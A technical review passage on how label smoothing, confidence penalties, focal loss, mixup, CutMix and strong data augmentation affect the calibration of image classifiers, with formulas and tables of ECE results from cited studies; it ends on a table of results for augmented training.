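Minderer and colleagues separated the improvement in ECE from the loss of confidence in an experiment. They trained EfficientNet-B4, a convolutional network, on ImageNet with several values of ε, then measured its ECE on clean and damaged photographs, before and after temperature scaling fitted on clean ones.

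Before temperature scaling, networks trained with label smoothing had the lowest ECE, and the best ε depended on how badly the photographs were damaged. After scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of damage. The best temperature also fell as ε rose, so smoothing made the networks less confident. ResNets behaved similarly.

Because of the cancellation described earlier, each amount of smoothing suits one level of damage, and whoever chooses ε before training does not know which level the network will meet. Minderer and colleagues argue that smoothing creates artificially underconfident models without improving their calibration in general. For calibration, they recommend training without smoothing and then rescaling. Müller and colleagues' results are consistent with this advice, since temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than smoothing in all three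 of their tasks, though only slightly in two.

Most models in the same study were slightly overconfident, but EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, a family of networks trained partly on labels produced by another network, was strongly underconfident on clean photographs. Its ECE improved as the photographs became more damaged. It was the only strongly underconfident family in the study and the only one trained with label smoothing, which Minderer and colleagues suggest may explain the underconfidence.

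This second piece of evidence is weaker than the EfficientNet-B4 experiment because it comes from a single family, and its results could reflect other unusual features of that family besides smoothing. NoisyStudent training also involves strong augmentation, dropout and stochastic depth. The EfficientNet-B4 networks differed only in ε, so the change in confidence must have come from the smoothing.

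### Related penalties on confidence

Several other methods lower confidence by changing the loss instead of the labels. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, tested a confidence penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the output's entropy from the loss:

$$L = -\log q_y - \beta H(q), \qquad H(q) = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

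Here q_y is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. The entropy H is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same amount, so the penalty favours outputs that spread their probability. Apart from a constant factor, label smoothing adds a closely related penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance, from the uniform distribution (equal probability for every class) to the output. This divergence depends on direction, and the confidence penalty measures it from the output to the uniform distribution.

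The direction affects how much confidence the network loses. The smoothing penalty grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero, whereas the confidence penalty cannot exceed a fixed value, so a small β has almost no effect on a network that is certain. With ten classes and an image whose class is certain, the loss with the confidence penalty is lowest at a confidence of about 0.9996 for β = 0.1 and about 0.48 for β = 1.

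Pereyra and colleagues used β = 1 for handwritten digits and β = 0.1 for CIFAR-10, which gave the best accuracy. On the digits, the error was 1.17% with the penalty, 1.23% with smoothing and 1.28% with dropout. They did not measure calibration, but they plotted the output probabilities. Dropout produced values close to 0 or 1, while smoothing and the penalty produced a wider spread. When Liu and colleagues later used a weight of 0.1, the penalty changed ECE only a little. It rose from 3.73% to 4.00% on Tiny-ImageNet and fell from 6.75% to 5.55% on the birds.

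Focal loss, another common alternative, multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − q_y)^γ, which reduces the influence of images that the network already classifies with high confidence. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020) proves that the output that minimises this loss differs from the true class probability, and shows that it can be underconfident. It also gives an exact formula for recovering the true probability. As with label smoothing, the underconfidence comes from the training objective itself and has a known correction that is not a temperature. In the bird experiment of Liu and colleagues, the focal-loss network had a best temperature of 0.8 and an ECE of 8.41%, worse than the ordinary network's 6.75%.

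Liu and colleagues proposed margin-based smoothing as an improvement on all three methods. They proved that the penalty in label smoothing approximates one that is proportional to the differences between the top logit and each of the others. Such a penalty always pulls the logits together, however close they already are, and taken alone it would make every class equally likely. Their version leaves differences below a margin m untouched:

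$$L = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda \sum_k \max\bigl(0,\; \max_j z_j - z_k - m\bigr)$$

They set λ to 0.1 and used held-out images to choose m = 6 for CIFAR-10 and m = 10 for Tiny-ImageNet. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, a top logit that is 10 above all the others corresponds to a confidence of 0.991, so the penalty applies only when the network is nearly certain. Label smoothing with ε = 0.05 trains the network towards a confidence of 0.950 on the same task.

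The higher limit improved calibration. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ECE of a ResNet-50 was 1.64% with the margin and 3.17% with ordinary smoothing, and on the bird dataset it was 2.78% against 5.16%. The best temperature on the bird dataset was 1.2, the same as for the one-hot network, so the margin reduced the calibration error without making the network underconfident. Removing the margin and increasing λ to 0.3 raised the ECE on Tiny-ImageNet to 21.93%, close to the 18.04% of equally strong label smoothing. This supports the paper's claim that the method without a margin is nearly the same as label smoothing.

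Label relaxation, which *probly* includes alongside smoothing, is similar, but it adds no loss once the network gives the labelled class a probability of at least 1 − α, where α is often 0.1. A network that gives the labelled class 0.97 therefore has no loss, whereas label smoothing with ε = 0.1 would pull that probability back to about 0.90.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The view that smoothing improves calibration is still common. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) repeats it, while pointing out that smoothing applies one constant to a whole dataset however much human annotators disagree about each image. An obvious photograph of a goldfish and a blurry one receive the same softened label. (Mixup and CutMix soften labels too, but by an amount that varies with each blended image.)

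Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026) argue in *FedLAS* that ordinary and margin-based smoothing correct only overconfidence, although a network can be overconfident on some training images and underconfident on others. Their method uses the length of the network's internal feature vector as a sign of its confidence and adjusts the smoothing in either direction. They report a lower ECE than recent alternatives with no loss of accuracy.

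Ordinary smoothing is better suited to language models, since most studies find them overconfident. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) recommends it for reducing that overconfidence, and explains that it lowers a model's confidence on all samples. This helps only when the model is already too confident.

*Last-layer committee machines for uncertainty estimations of benthic imagery* (Gillis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of smoothing on networks with different starting points. It compares networks trained with and without smoothing of 0.1 on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, and on German Bank and Substrate, two sets of seafloor photographs with five classes each. The table gives the results for the plain networks. The paper's ECE formula sums the errors of all classes, so its values are not comparable with those from other studies.

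| Dataset | Accuracy without smoothing (%) | ECE without smoothing | ECE with smoothing | ECE with smoothing, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 | 0.001 | 0.208 | 0.003 |
| German Bank | 79.0 | 0.062 | 0.023 | 0.070 |
| Substrate | 88.3 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.036 |

The MNIST network was almost perfectly calibrated without smoothing, so smoothing could only make its calibration worse. Temperature scaling then removed nearly all of the error that smoothing had added. The German Bank network started with a larger calibration error, which smoothing reduced.

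Gillis and colleagues conclude that smoothing produces underconfidence and often raises ECE before rescaling, but their full results are more mixed. On each dataset, they tested three ways of making predictions, each with and without class weights, which make rare classes count for more in the loss. Smoothing raised ECE in all six set-ups on MNIST, one of six on German Bank and five of six on Substrate. Two of the five increases on Substrate were in set-ups without class weights, and both were 0.01 or less.

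On Substrate with class weights, the plain network's ECE rose from 0.055 to 0.302 with label smoothing, and its accuracy fell from 83.2% to 76.1%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE only to 0.234. Label smoothing on its own should leave accuracy nearly unchanged and produce an error that rescaling mostly removes, so the interaction between smoothing and the class weights probably caused most of the damage.

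## Mixup and CutMix

Label smoothing takes the same share of probability away from the correct class in every training example. Mixup and CutMix train a network on combinations of two images and soften the labels by mixing them in the same proportions. Their effect on confidence is harder to calculate because the softened labels belong to combined images, while people use the network on ordinary ones.

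### How the methods combine images

Mixup pairs each training image x_i, which has the one-hot label y_i, with another training image x_j chosen at random. It then draws a number λ between 0 and 1 and forms a new image and label:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

The network trains on these mixed images with the usual cross-entropy loss. If λ is 0.7 and the images show a cat and a dog, the input looks like a cat with a faint dog overlaid, and the target is 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. Each image's partner and λ change throughout training, so the network almost never sees the same input twice.

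The number λ comes from the Beta(α, α) distribution, whose density is proportional to (λ(1 − λ))^(α−1). When α is 1, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. An α below 1 makes values near 0 and 1 the most common, so most blends consist mainly of one image. An α above 1 makes values near 0.5 the most common. As α approaches 0, mixup becomes ordinary training.

CutMix draws λ in the same way, then cuts a rectangle covering a share 1 − λ of the second image and pastes it over the same place in the first, instead of averaging pixels. A 112 by 112 pixel patch covers a quarter of a 224 by 224 image, so the label becomes 0.75 for the first class and 0.25 for the second.

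### Mixup as training on shrunken data

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Mixup Regularization* that mixup is equivalent to ordinary training on a modified dataset with noise. The proof starts from the fact that a blend of 30% cat and 70% dog is also a blend of 70% dog and 30% cat, so every blend can be described by its larger part. The share of the larger part, θ, lies between 0.5 and 1, and its average is θ̄.

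Now take all the blends in which image x_i is the larger part, and average them over every partner and every θ. With x̄ and ȳ as the average image and average label of the training set, the result is

$$\tilde{x}_i = \bar{x} + \bar{\theta}(x_i - \bar{x}), \qquad \tilde{y}_i = \bar{y} + \bar{\theta}(y_i - \bar{y})$$

On average, mixup moves an image and its label towards the training-set mean by the same factor. Each blend differs from this shrunken point by random noise that averages zero, so mixup is exactly equivalent to ordinary training on the shrunken points with that noise added. The noise in the image and the noise in the label are linked, because blending with a dog picture moves the image towards that picture and the label towards "dog".

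If all K classes are equally common, ȳ gives each class 1/K, and the shrunken label is the label-smoothing target with ε = 1 − θ̄. The average share has a formula:

$$\bar{\theta} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4^{\alpha}\,\alpha\,B(\alpha,\alpha)}$$

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes the Beta density integrate to one. The table gives its value for several settings, with the share of blends that consist almost entirely of one image.

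| α | Average larger share θ̄ | Equivalent smoothing ε | Blends that are over 99% one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 4% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2% |

Mixup with α = 0.2 softens labels by the same amount, on average, as the usual label smoothing of 0.1. With α = 0.8, a common choice for vision transformers, it softens them more than twice as much.

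### Why confidence falls on unblended images

These figures do not by themselves imply underconfidence, because mixup gives soft labels to blended images, whereas label smoothing gives them to ordinary photographs. A flexible enough network could learn to recognise blends, giving "cat" a probability of 0.7 when a cat photograph makes up 70% of the blend and nearly 1 in a normal cat photograph. It would then fit the mixup labels perfectly without being underconfident on normal photographs.

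One reason real networks fall short of this may be that they see few unblended images in training. At α = 1, only 2% of blends are more than 99% one image, so the network's confidence on an unblended image is largely an extrapolation from blended ones. At α = 0.2 the figure is 42%, which gives the network many more examples from which to learn high confidence on unblended images. If this explanation is right, underconfidence should grow with α, and it does in the experiments described below.

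Carratino and colleagues point out that Mixup trains a function from shrunken images to shrunken labels, and that an ordinary test image lies outside the region the shrunken images occupy. This need not lower confidence. If the training data average zero and the network's outputs grow in proportion to its inputs, an unshrunken image produces logits larger than its shrunken version's by a factor of 1/θ̄, which is exactly the correction the theory requires. In real networks, outputs are only roughly proportional to inputs.

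The noise in the theorem also makes predictions change gradually between one training image and another. Carratino and colleagues approximate it as a penalty on the slope of the network's output, which pulls that slope towards the slope of a simple linear model. Predictions that changed in a perfectly straight line would still reach full confidence at an unblended training image, so gradual change alone does not make the network underconfident on its training images. But a new photograph of a cat lies some distance from every training cat, and a network whose confidence fades steadily over that distance will probably give it less than full confidence. *Pushing Boundaries* (2024) describes a related pattern in the network's last layer, where the blend λ indicates the softmax probabilities.

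Carratino and colleagues tested their explanation by shrinking the test images too, moving each one towards the average training image by the factor θ̄. They then ran the network and scaled the output back up by 1/θ̄. When the classes are equally common, this last step is temperature scaling with T = θ̄, which is 0.82 at α = 0.5. It doesn't exactly reverse mixup's shrinking of the labels, because the labels are probabilities and the correction is applied to logits. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with α = 0.5.

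| Test images | Accuracy, standard (%) | Accuracy, shrunken (%) | ECE, standard | ECE, shrunken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.7 | 77.8 | 0.071 | 0.028 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 65.8 | 65.9 | 0.042 | 0.072 |
| ImageNet-C | 47.6 | 47.2 | 0.079 | 0.110 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the procedure generally improved accuracy, loss and ECE. It always made networks trained without mixup worse, so it corrects something specific to mixup. At α = 0.25, where there was less to correct, it raised the ECE on ImageNet from 0.024 to 0.029.

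This only weakly supports the idea that test images lie in the wrong place. Of the two changes, only shrinking the images can affect accuracy, and it raised ImageNet accuracy by about 0.1 points. The much larger improvement in ECE could come from the temperature alone.

The figures fit an underconfident network. Its calibration error falls from 0.071 on ImageNet to 0.042 on ImageNet-V2, although it gets 12% more of the V2 photographs wrong. Raising its confidence reduces the calibration error on ImageNet but increases it on ImageNet-V2. ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA behaved similarly. If the full softening of 0.18 had carried over to ordinary photographs, the network would have been underconfident by about 0.18 × 0.78 = 0.14. The measured error on ImageNet is half that, which suggests that networks partly learn to treat blended and unblended images differently.

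### Mixup as a cure for overconfidence

Mixup's reputation for improving calibration comes mainly from Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*. They trained convolutional networks on STL-10, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet, and on three text datasets, where they blended the words' numerical representations. Without mixup, a network trained on CIFAR-100 began underconfident and ended overconfident, because its confidence kept rising after its accuracy levelled off. With mixup, confidence stayed much closer to accuracy. Training for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 200 did not bring the overconfidence back.

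The best calibration came from α between 0.2 and 0.4. At larger values, overconfidence continued to fall but ECE rose, because the networks had become underconfident. Their results for ResNet-18 include both a moderate and a strong setting:

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 0.023 | 78.3 | 0.049 |
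| Mixup, α = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.2 | 0.019 | 79.6 | 0.035 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.0 | 0.100 | 79.5 | 0.091 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 95.5 | 0.089 | 79.1 | 0.066 |

The stronger setting hardly changed accuracy but raised ECE on CIFAR-10 to 0.100, four times that of ordinary training. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the error rate, here 0.04. At least 0.06 of the ECE must therefore come from underconfidence. By the same reasoning, a network is at least partly underconfident whenever its ECE is larger than its error rate.

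Thulasidasan and colleagues then tested whether the calibration benefit came from the blended images or the blended labels. They blended images as before but gave each blend the one-hot label of the image that made up the larger part. The benefit disappeared, so they attributed it to the blended labels.

Later results only partly agree. In *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023) trained a ResNet-34 with full mixup and with a version that blends images but keeps one-hot labels. The table gives the ECE in percent.

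| α | CIFAR-10, full mixup | CIFAR-10, images only | CIFAR-100, full mixup | CIFAR-100, images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 3.65 | 3.65 | 13.00 | 13.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 2.74 | 3.06 | 8.09 |
| 0.5 | 6.85 | 2.19 | 8.06 | 10.51 |
| 1 | 12.30 | 1.92 | 11.92 | 9.90 |

Blending the images alone reduced ECE here, probably because it makes the training set harder to memorise. The soft labels had a stronger effect, which improved calibration at α = 0.1 but worsened it on CIFAR-10 at higher values. At α = 1, the full-mixup network misclassified only 4% of the CIFAR-10 images, so at least 8 of its 12.3 points of ECE came from underconfidence. The same amount of image blending with one-hot labels left an ECE of 1.9, which indicates that most of mixup's underconfidence comes from its soft labels.

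Thulasidasan and colleagues suggested combining mixup with other methods, including ensembles. Ensembles usually lower confidence as well, so the combination can overshoot.

### When mixup helps and when it hurts

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, proved for a simple classification problem that mixup's benefit to calibration depends on how many parameters the model has relative to its training examples. Points in p dimensions belong to one of two equally common classes, one centred on μ and the other on −μ, both with variance σ² in every direction. The classifier estimates μ by averaging n training points, after reversing the sign of those in the second class. It gives a point x log-odds of 2μ̂·x/σ², where μ̂ is the estimate.

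Each dimension adds some noise to the estimate, which makes μ̂ too long and the classifier overconfident. From this set-up one can work out the temperature that would correct it, approximately:

$$T^* = 1 + \frac{\sigma^2 p}{n\,\lVert\mu\rVert^2}$$

Mixup shortens the estimate μ̂ by multiplying it by the average of λ² + (1 − λ)², which is (α + 1)/(2α + 1) when λ follows Beta(α, α). At α = 1 this factor is 2/3, which is the same as dividing the logits by 1.5. If T* is 1.5, mixup corrects the classifier almost perfectly. If the classifier is trained on far more examples than it has parameters, T* is close to 1, and mixup makes a nearly calibrated classifier underconfident.

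The theorems of Zhang and colleagues agree with this calculation. Some setting of the Beta distribution lowers the ECE when p is comparable to n, but any fixed setting raises it when p is small enough relative to n. Zhang and colleagues also trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with α = 1, varying the width from 10 to 3,000 units and the depth from 1 to 24 hidden layers. Mixup reduced the ECE of the larger networks and sometimes increased that of the smaller ones.

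The theorem guarantees an improvement only for some values of α, and it describes a classifier with no other protection against overconfidence. Mixup may therefore not help every modern image network, even though these networks have many parameters. A network whose training already limits overconfidence has less to gain from mixup, as it does from label smoothing.

The main early dissent came from Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020) in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained several kinds of deep convolutional networks, with and without dropout, on five datasets. They started from networks pretrained on ImageNet for the bird and car photographs. The table gives averages over all the networks.

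| Dataset | ECE without mixup (%) | ECE with mixup (%) | Wrong answers with mixup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 11.57 | 3.71 | 20.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.41 | 4.35 | 4.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.90 | 5.00 | 3.6 |
| Birds (200 species) | 2.39 | 14.22 | 20.4 |
| Cars (196 models) | 2.06 | 18.13 | 13.3 |

Mixup improved calibration only on CIFAR-100, where the ordinary networks were worst calibrated. On the cars and house numbers, the ECE with mixup exceeds the error rate, so part of the ECE must come from underconfidence. For the cars, that part is at least 4.8 points.

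Maroñas and colleagues argue that mixup smooths predictions without any information about how uncertain the data are. It assumes that class probabilities change linearly between two images, so the result should be calibrated only if that is true. They suggest that their results differ from those of 2019 because their networks are deeper, which is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' finding that mixup helps larger networks more. The networks' ECE without mixup explains the results better than depth does, since the networks that mixup harmed had an average ECE of 3.4% or less without it.

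To remedy this, they also proposed a second loss term that penalises the squared difference between average confidence and accuracy during training. With mixup, this reduced the ECE on cars from 18.13% to 2.84% and on birds from 14.22% to 4.95%, with no loss of accuracy on either.

### Adjusting mixup to the data

Some blends have wrong labels. If a blend of two digits looks like a third, its label names two digits that the image does not resemble. Thulasidasan and colleagues thought such wrong labels help explain the underconfidence at large α, when more blends lie far from any real image. Bouniot and colleagues proved a lower bound on the chance of a wrong label, which grows with the distance between the two classes. They also found that blending only similar pairs gave better calibration than blending only dissimilar ones.

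Blending only similar pairs also lowered accuracy if it ruled out too many combinations. Bouniot and colleagues therefore keep every pair but vary the strength of the blend. They compute the squared distance between two images' internal representations, divide it by the average for the batch (the group of images in one training step) to get d, and draw λ from Beta(τ, τ) with

$$\tau = \tau_{\max}\exp\left(-\frac{d-1}{2\tau_{\text{std}}^2}\right)$$

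In effect, each pair has its own α. With the defaults τ_max = 1 and τ_std = 0.25, a pair with d = 0.9 has τ ≈ 2.2, which makes strong blends likely, while a pair with d = 1.1 has τ ≈ 0.45, so one image usually dominates.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the best version had an ECE of 1.81% and 2.72%, compared with 2.02% and 3.06% for ordinary mixup with α = 0.1. These differences are within the variation between training runs, but the best version was more accurate, by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 points on CIFAR-100. A small α already avoids most of the underconfidence, and adjusting the blends to the data recovers the accuracy lost with a small α. On ImageNet, the method reduced the ECE of a small vision transformer to 3.9%, compared with 5.8% with ordinary mixup and 9.0% with neither.

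RegMixup is a simpler change. Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *RegMixup*, kept the ordinary cross-entropy loss on unblended images and added the mixup loss to it, so the network sees clean images at every step. They had found that networks trained on blends alone spread their probability over many classes for all inputs, which made it hard to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. (Thulasidasan and colleagues had found mixup slightly better than ordinary training at detecting images from unseen classes.)

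If a shortage of clean images causes the underconfidence, RegMixup should reduce it. In Bouniot and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-101, RegMixup had a lower ECE than mixup on CIFAR-10 (1.64% against 2.20%) but a higher one on CIFAR-100 (6.72% against 5.77%) and Tiny-ImageNet (10.19% against 5.49%). It was more accurate than mixup on all three. ECE doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, so these figures can't show whether RegMixup reduced underconfidence.

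Two papers from 2025 treat underconfidence as a known drawback of mixup. *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) reports that a large α tends to cause underconfidence, so the choice of α is a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) also offers a correction for underconfidence. Both papers compare their methods with MIT (mixup inference in training), which recovers the network's outputs for the unblended images from its outputs for blends but requires considerably more computation.

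### CutMix in 2026

CutMix labels can be inaccurate because the area of a patch is a poor guide to what the patch shows. Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *OA-CutMix*, used a segmentation model, which marks the pixels belonging to an object, to measure how much of each object remained visible in CutMix images from ImageNet. The labels differed from the visible shares by 21.5 percentage points on average. In 13.3% of the images, the pasted patch contained no part of its object, yet its class still received an average weight of 15.3%. In another 3.7%, the patch completely hid the first image's object, but that object's class kept an average weight of 45.4%.

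Confidence also falls on ordinary images because some CutMix images look much like them, such as a photograph of a dog with a patch of grass pasted into one corner. The grass doesn't show which class the patch came from, so the network's expected loss is lowest when it moves some probability from "dog" to other classes. It may then do the same for an unaltered photograph of a dog on grass.

Nauen and colleagues trained networks from scratch, varying the blending method but keeping the schedule and other augmentation the same. They then kept CutMix's images but based the labels on the visible area of each object. The table gives the ECE in percent for ResNet-50 and for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. ImageNet-200 contains the full-resolution ImageNet photographs for the 200 classes in Tiny-ImageNet.

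| Training | ResNet-50, ImageNet-200 | ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | DeiT-S, ImageNet-200 | DeiT-S, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blending | 4.39 | 15.46 | 11.19 | 30.36 |
| Mixup | 17.58 | 5.99 | 6.02 | 5.42 |
| CutMix | 11.84 | 5.26 | 11.06 | 5.98 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 17.99 | 3.44 | 7.16 | 5.31 |
| CutMix with corrected labels | 4.97 | 6.87 | 1.66 | 9.15 |

Both methods greatly reduced ECE on Tiny-ImageNet, where networks trained without blending were very badly calibrated. On ImageNet-200, where a ResNet-50 trained without blending was already fairly well calibrated, CutMix nearly tripled ECE and mixup quadrupled it. Averages across datasets hide these opposite effects. Over six combinations of ResNet and dataset, the mean ECE was 9.33% without blending and 9.08% with CutMix.

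The ResNet-50 trained with mixup misclassified 12.3% of the ImageNet-200 test images, so at least 5.3 points of its 17.58% ECE were underconfidence. With CutMix, the ECE is just below the error rate, so the same check cannot show whether the network was underconfident. The results with corrected labels suggest that it was. These labels more often give nearly all the weight to one class, so they should raise confidence, and they cut the ECE on ImageNet-200 from 11.84% to 4.97%. On Tiny-ImageNet, where the networks seem to need more softening, the corrected labels gave a higher ECE than ordinary CutMix. The images were identical with both sets of labels, so the labels must have caused the change in ECE on both datasets.

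CutMix had much less effect on calibration in semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. In *The Impact of CutMix on Reliability and Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, Landgraf and Ulrich (2026) trained six networks on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and applied CutMix half of the time. The ECE on ordinary scenes was between 0.027 and 0.034 with or without CutMix, and no network's ECE changed by more than 0.006. In simulated fog, CutMix improved the calibration of most of the networks.

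A small loss of confidence could produce the improvement in fog by offsetting overconfidence, but it does not explain another of Landgraf and Ulrich's results. They marked as uncertain the half of each image's pixels with the most spread-out probabilities. In five of the six networks, CutMix increased the share of wrong pixels that fell in that half, for example from 73% to 84% in the smallest convolutional network. Lower confidence alone would not change this share, because it would not change how the pixels rank.

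Segmentation networks may also avoid the soft labels that affect classifiers. When CutMix pastes a patch into a street scene, it can paste the patch's pixel labels too, so each pixel keeps a one-hot label. Landgraf and Ulrich give only the usual formula for blended labels, so it is unclear whether their networks trained on soft labels.

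## Augmentation that changes the image but not the label

Most data augmentation leaves the label alone. Training randomly crops, recolours or distorts a photograph of a cat, but the target stays at probability 1 for "cat". Unlike Mixup and CutMix, this kind of augmentation does not soften the labels, so any underconfidence it causes must come from the altered images. The usual explanation is that these images are harder to classify than the ordinary photographs in a test set, and that the network's confidence stays at the level that suited the harder images.

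Five common methods are:

| Method | What it does to a training image |
|---|---|
| Random cropping | Keeps only a randomly placed part of the image |
| Random Erasing | Covers a random rectangle with noise |
| RandAugment | Applies several operations from a fixed list, such as rotation, shearing and contrast changes, at one preset strength |
| TrivialAugment | Applies one operation from a similar list at a random, sometimes extreme, strength |
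| AugMix | Applies chains of up to three such operations and averages the result with the original image |

All five depend on the label still fitting the altered image, and with strong settings it may not. A tight crop of the cat photograph may contain only the sofa. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, expect this to cause overconfidence, because the network is trained to predict the label with full confidence from an image that no longer supports it.

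Whether the network becomes overconfident or underconfident depends on whether it can memorise its altered images. Suppose a crop of a cat photograph shows only the sofa. If the network can recognise which photograph the crop came from, it can learn to answer "cat" with near certainty. If it cannot, it minimises its loss by giving "cat" a probability equal to the share of cat photographs among similar crops. Low confidence could spread to ordinary photographs only in this second case.

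### Calibration on the training images

The argument for underconfidence starts from a network's confidence on its own training images, which Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, studied directly. They split the test error in calibration into two parts:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \left|\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}\right|$$

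This holds for any two numbers, so the interest lies in what they measured for each part. On the training images, ECE was close to zero at every stage of training, even while the network still misclassified many of them. The difference between the two ECEs was never larger than the difference between the two error rates:

$$\left|\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}\right| \le \left|\text{error}_{\text{test}} - \text{error}_{\text{train}}\right|$$

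Both are patterns seen in experiments on networks trained with cross-entropy, and Carrell and colleagues say that neither holds universally. They trained networks ranging from AlexNet (2012) to vision transformers on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10. They trained some networks on the same 10,000 pictures of cars and trucks 100 times, and others on new pictures in every pass.

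For the first 1,000 batches, a vision transformer trained on the fixed set had ECEs below 0.05 on both training and test images, although its test error was above 20%. As it then began to fit its training images almost perfectly, its training ECE approached zero and its test ECE approached its test error, the most the bound allows. The network that kept receiving new images stayed well calibrated on test images throughout. Experiments with ten classes gave similar results.

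The training ECE is low partly because training can scale all the logits by changing the last layer's weights, so it has already chosen the best temperature for the images it trains on. If training minimises the cross-entropy without penalising the weights, the best temperature on those images is 1.

Carrell and colleagues expect heavy augmentation to improve calibration because it narrows the gap between training and test error. But they trained without augmentation, and their bound uses absolute values, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

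### From harder images to low confidence

Augmentation can make a network less accurate on its training images than on test images. Suppose its accuracy is 70% on altered training images and 80% on clean test images. If it is calibrated on the altered images, its mean confidence there is also 70%. If that confidence carried over to the test images, the network would be underconfident by 10 points. An ECE of that size would be within the bound, but the experiments of Carrell and colleagues do not show that it would occur, so underconfidence is an inference from their results.

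A flexible network could avoid the problem by giving low confidence only to spoiled images. In the following example, a quarter of the altered images have lost most of the object, and network A can tell which ones, unlike network B.

| Altered training images | Share | Accuracy | Confidence, network A | Confidence, network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object still visible | 75% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
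| Object mostly lost | 25% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both networks are perfectly calibrated on the altered images. On clean photographs, where the object is always visible, A has a confidence of 0.80 and is still calibrated, while B has a confidence of 0.70 and is underconfident. A also has the lower training loss, so training favours it whenever the network can detect the damage. A crop that shows only a sofa should be easy to distinguish from a whole cat.

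The argument therefore works only if something links the network's confidence on clean photographs to its confidence on spoiled ones. Pressure to give every version of an image the same output would create this link. For example, a photograph of a horse in a field and one of a cow in a field both have crops that show only grass, and the best output for such a crop is half "horse" and half "cow". If the network must also give similar outputs to a photograph and its crops, its output for the full horse photograph moves towards half and half.

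Some training methods apply this pressure explicitly. The original AugMix adds a loss term that penalises disagreement between versions of an image. *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues, 2021) describes another method, which computes the loss from the average of the probabilities for several versions. In its example, a two-class network produces logits of 10 and −10 for one version, and −1 and 1 for another. Averaging the probabilities gives the first class about 0.56. Averaging the logits gives it more than 0.999, so the disagreement hardly affects the loss. A network trained on averaged probabilities can reach a low loss only if its outputs agree.

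Standard training has no such term, because it uses one altered version of each image at a time. Any link between clean and spoiled images would have to arise because the network can't fully tell them apart or because it sees few unaltered photographs in training.

Even with a link, a network that is calibrated on its altered training images can be underconfident on clean test images only if it is less accurate on the altered images than on the clean ones, because networks are normally at least as confident on clean images as on altered ones. Memorisation raises accuracy on the altered images and distortion lowers it, so the condition is most likely to hold with a large dataset and strong augmentation. Anyone who trains a network can check it by comparing the two accuracies.

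### Measurements with strong augmentation

In *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023) report measurements of networks trained with strong augmentation and one-hot labels. They trained a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100 with AugMix or with RandAug, a variant of RandAugment that applies one operation at a random strength. They also tested adversarial training, which makes tiny changes to each image's pixels, chosen to raise the network's loss as much as possible. The table includes versions with label smoothing of 0.02 and with AutoLabel, their method for adjusting the labels. Damaged images are the test photographs after 17 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, have been applied.

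| Training | Accuracy, clean (%) | ECE, clean (%) | ECE, damaged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.5 | 6.1 | 17.6 |
| RandAug | 82.0 | 4.1 | 13.0 |
| RandAug with label smoothing | 82.2 | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| RandAug with AutoLabel | 82.7 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
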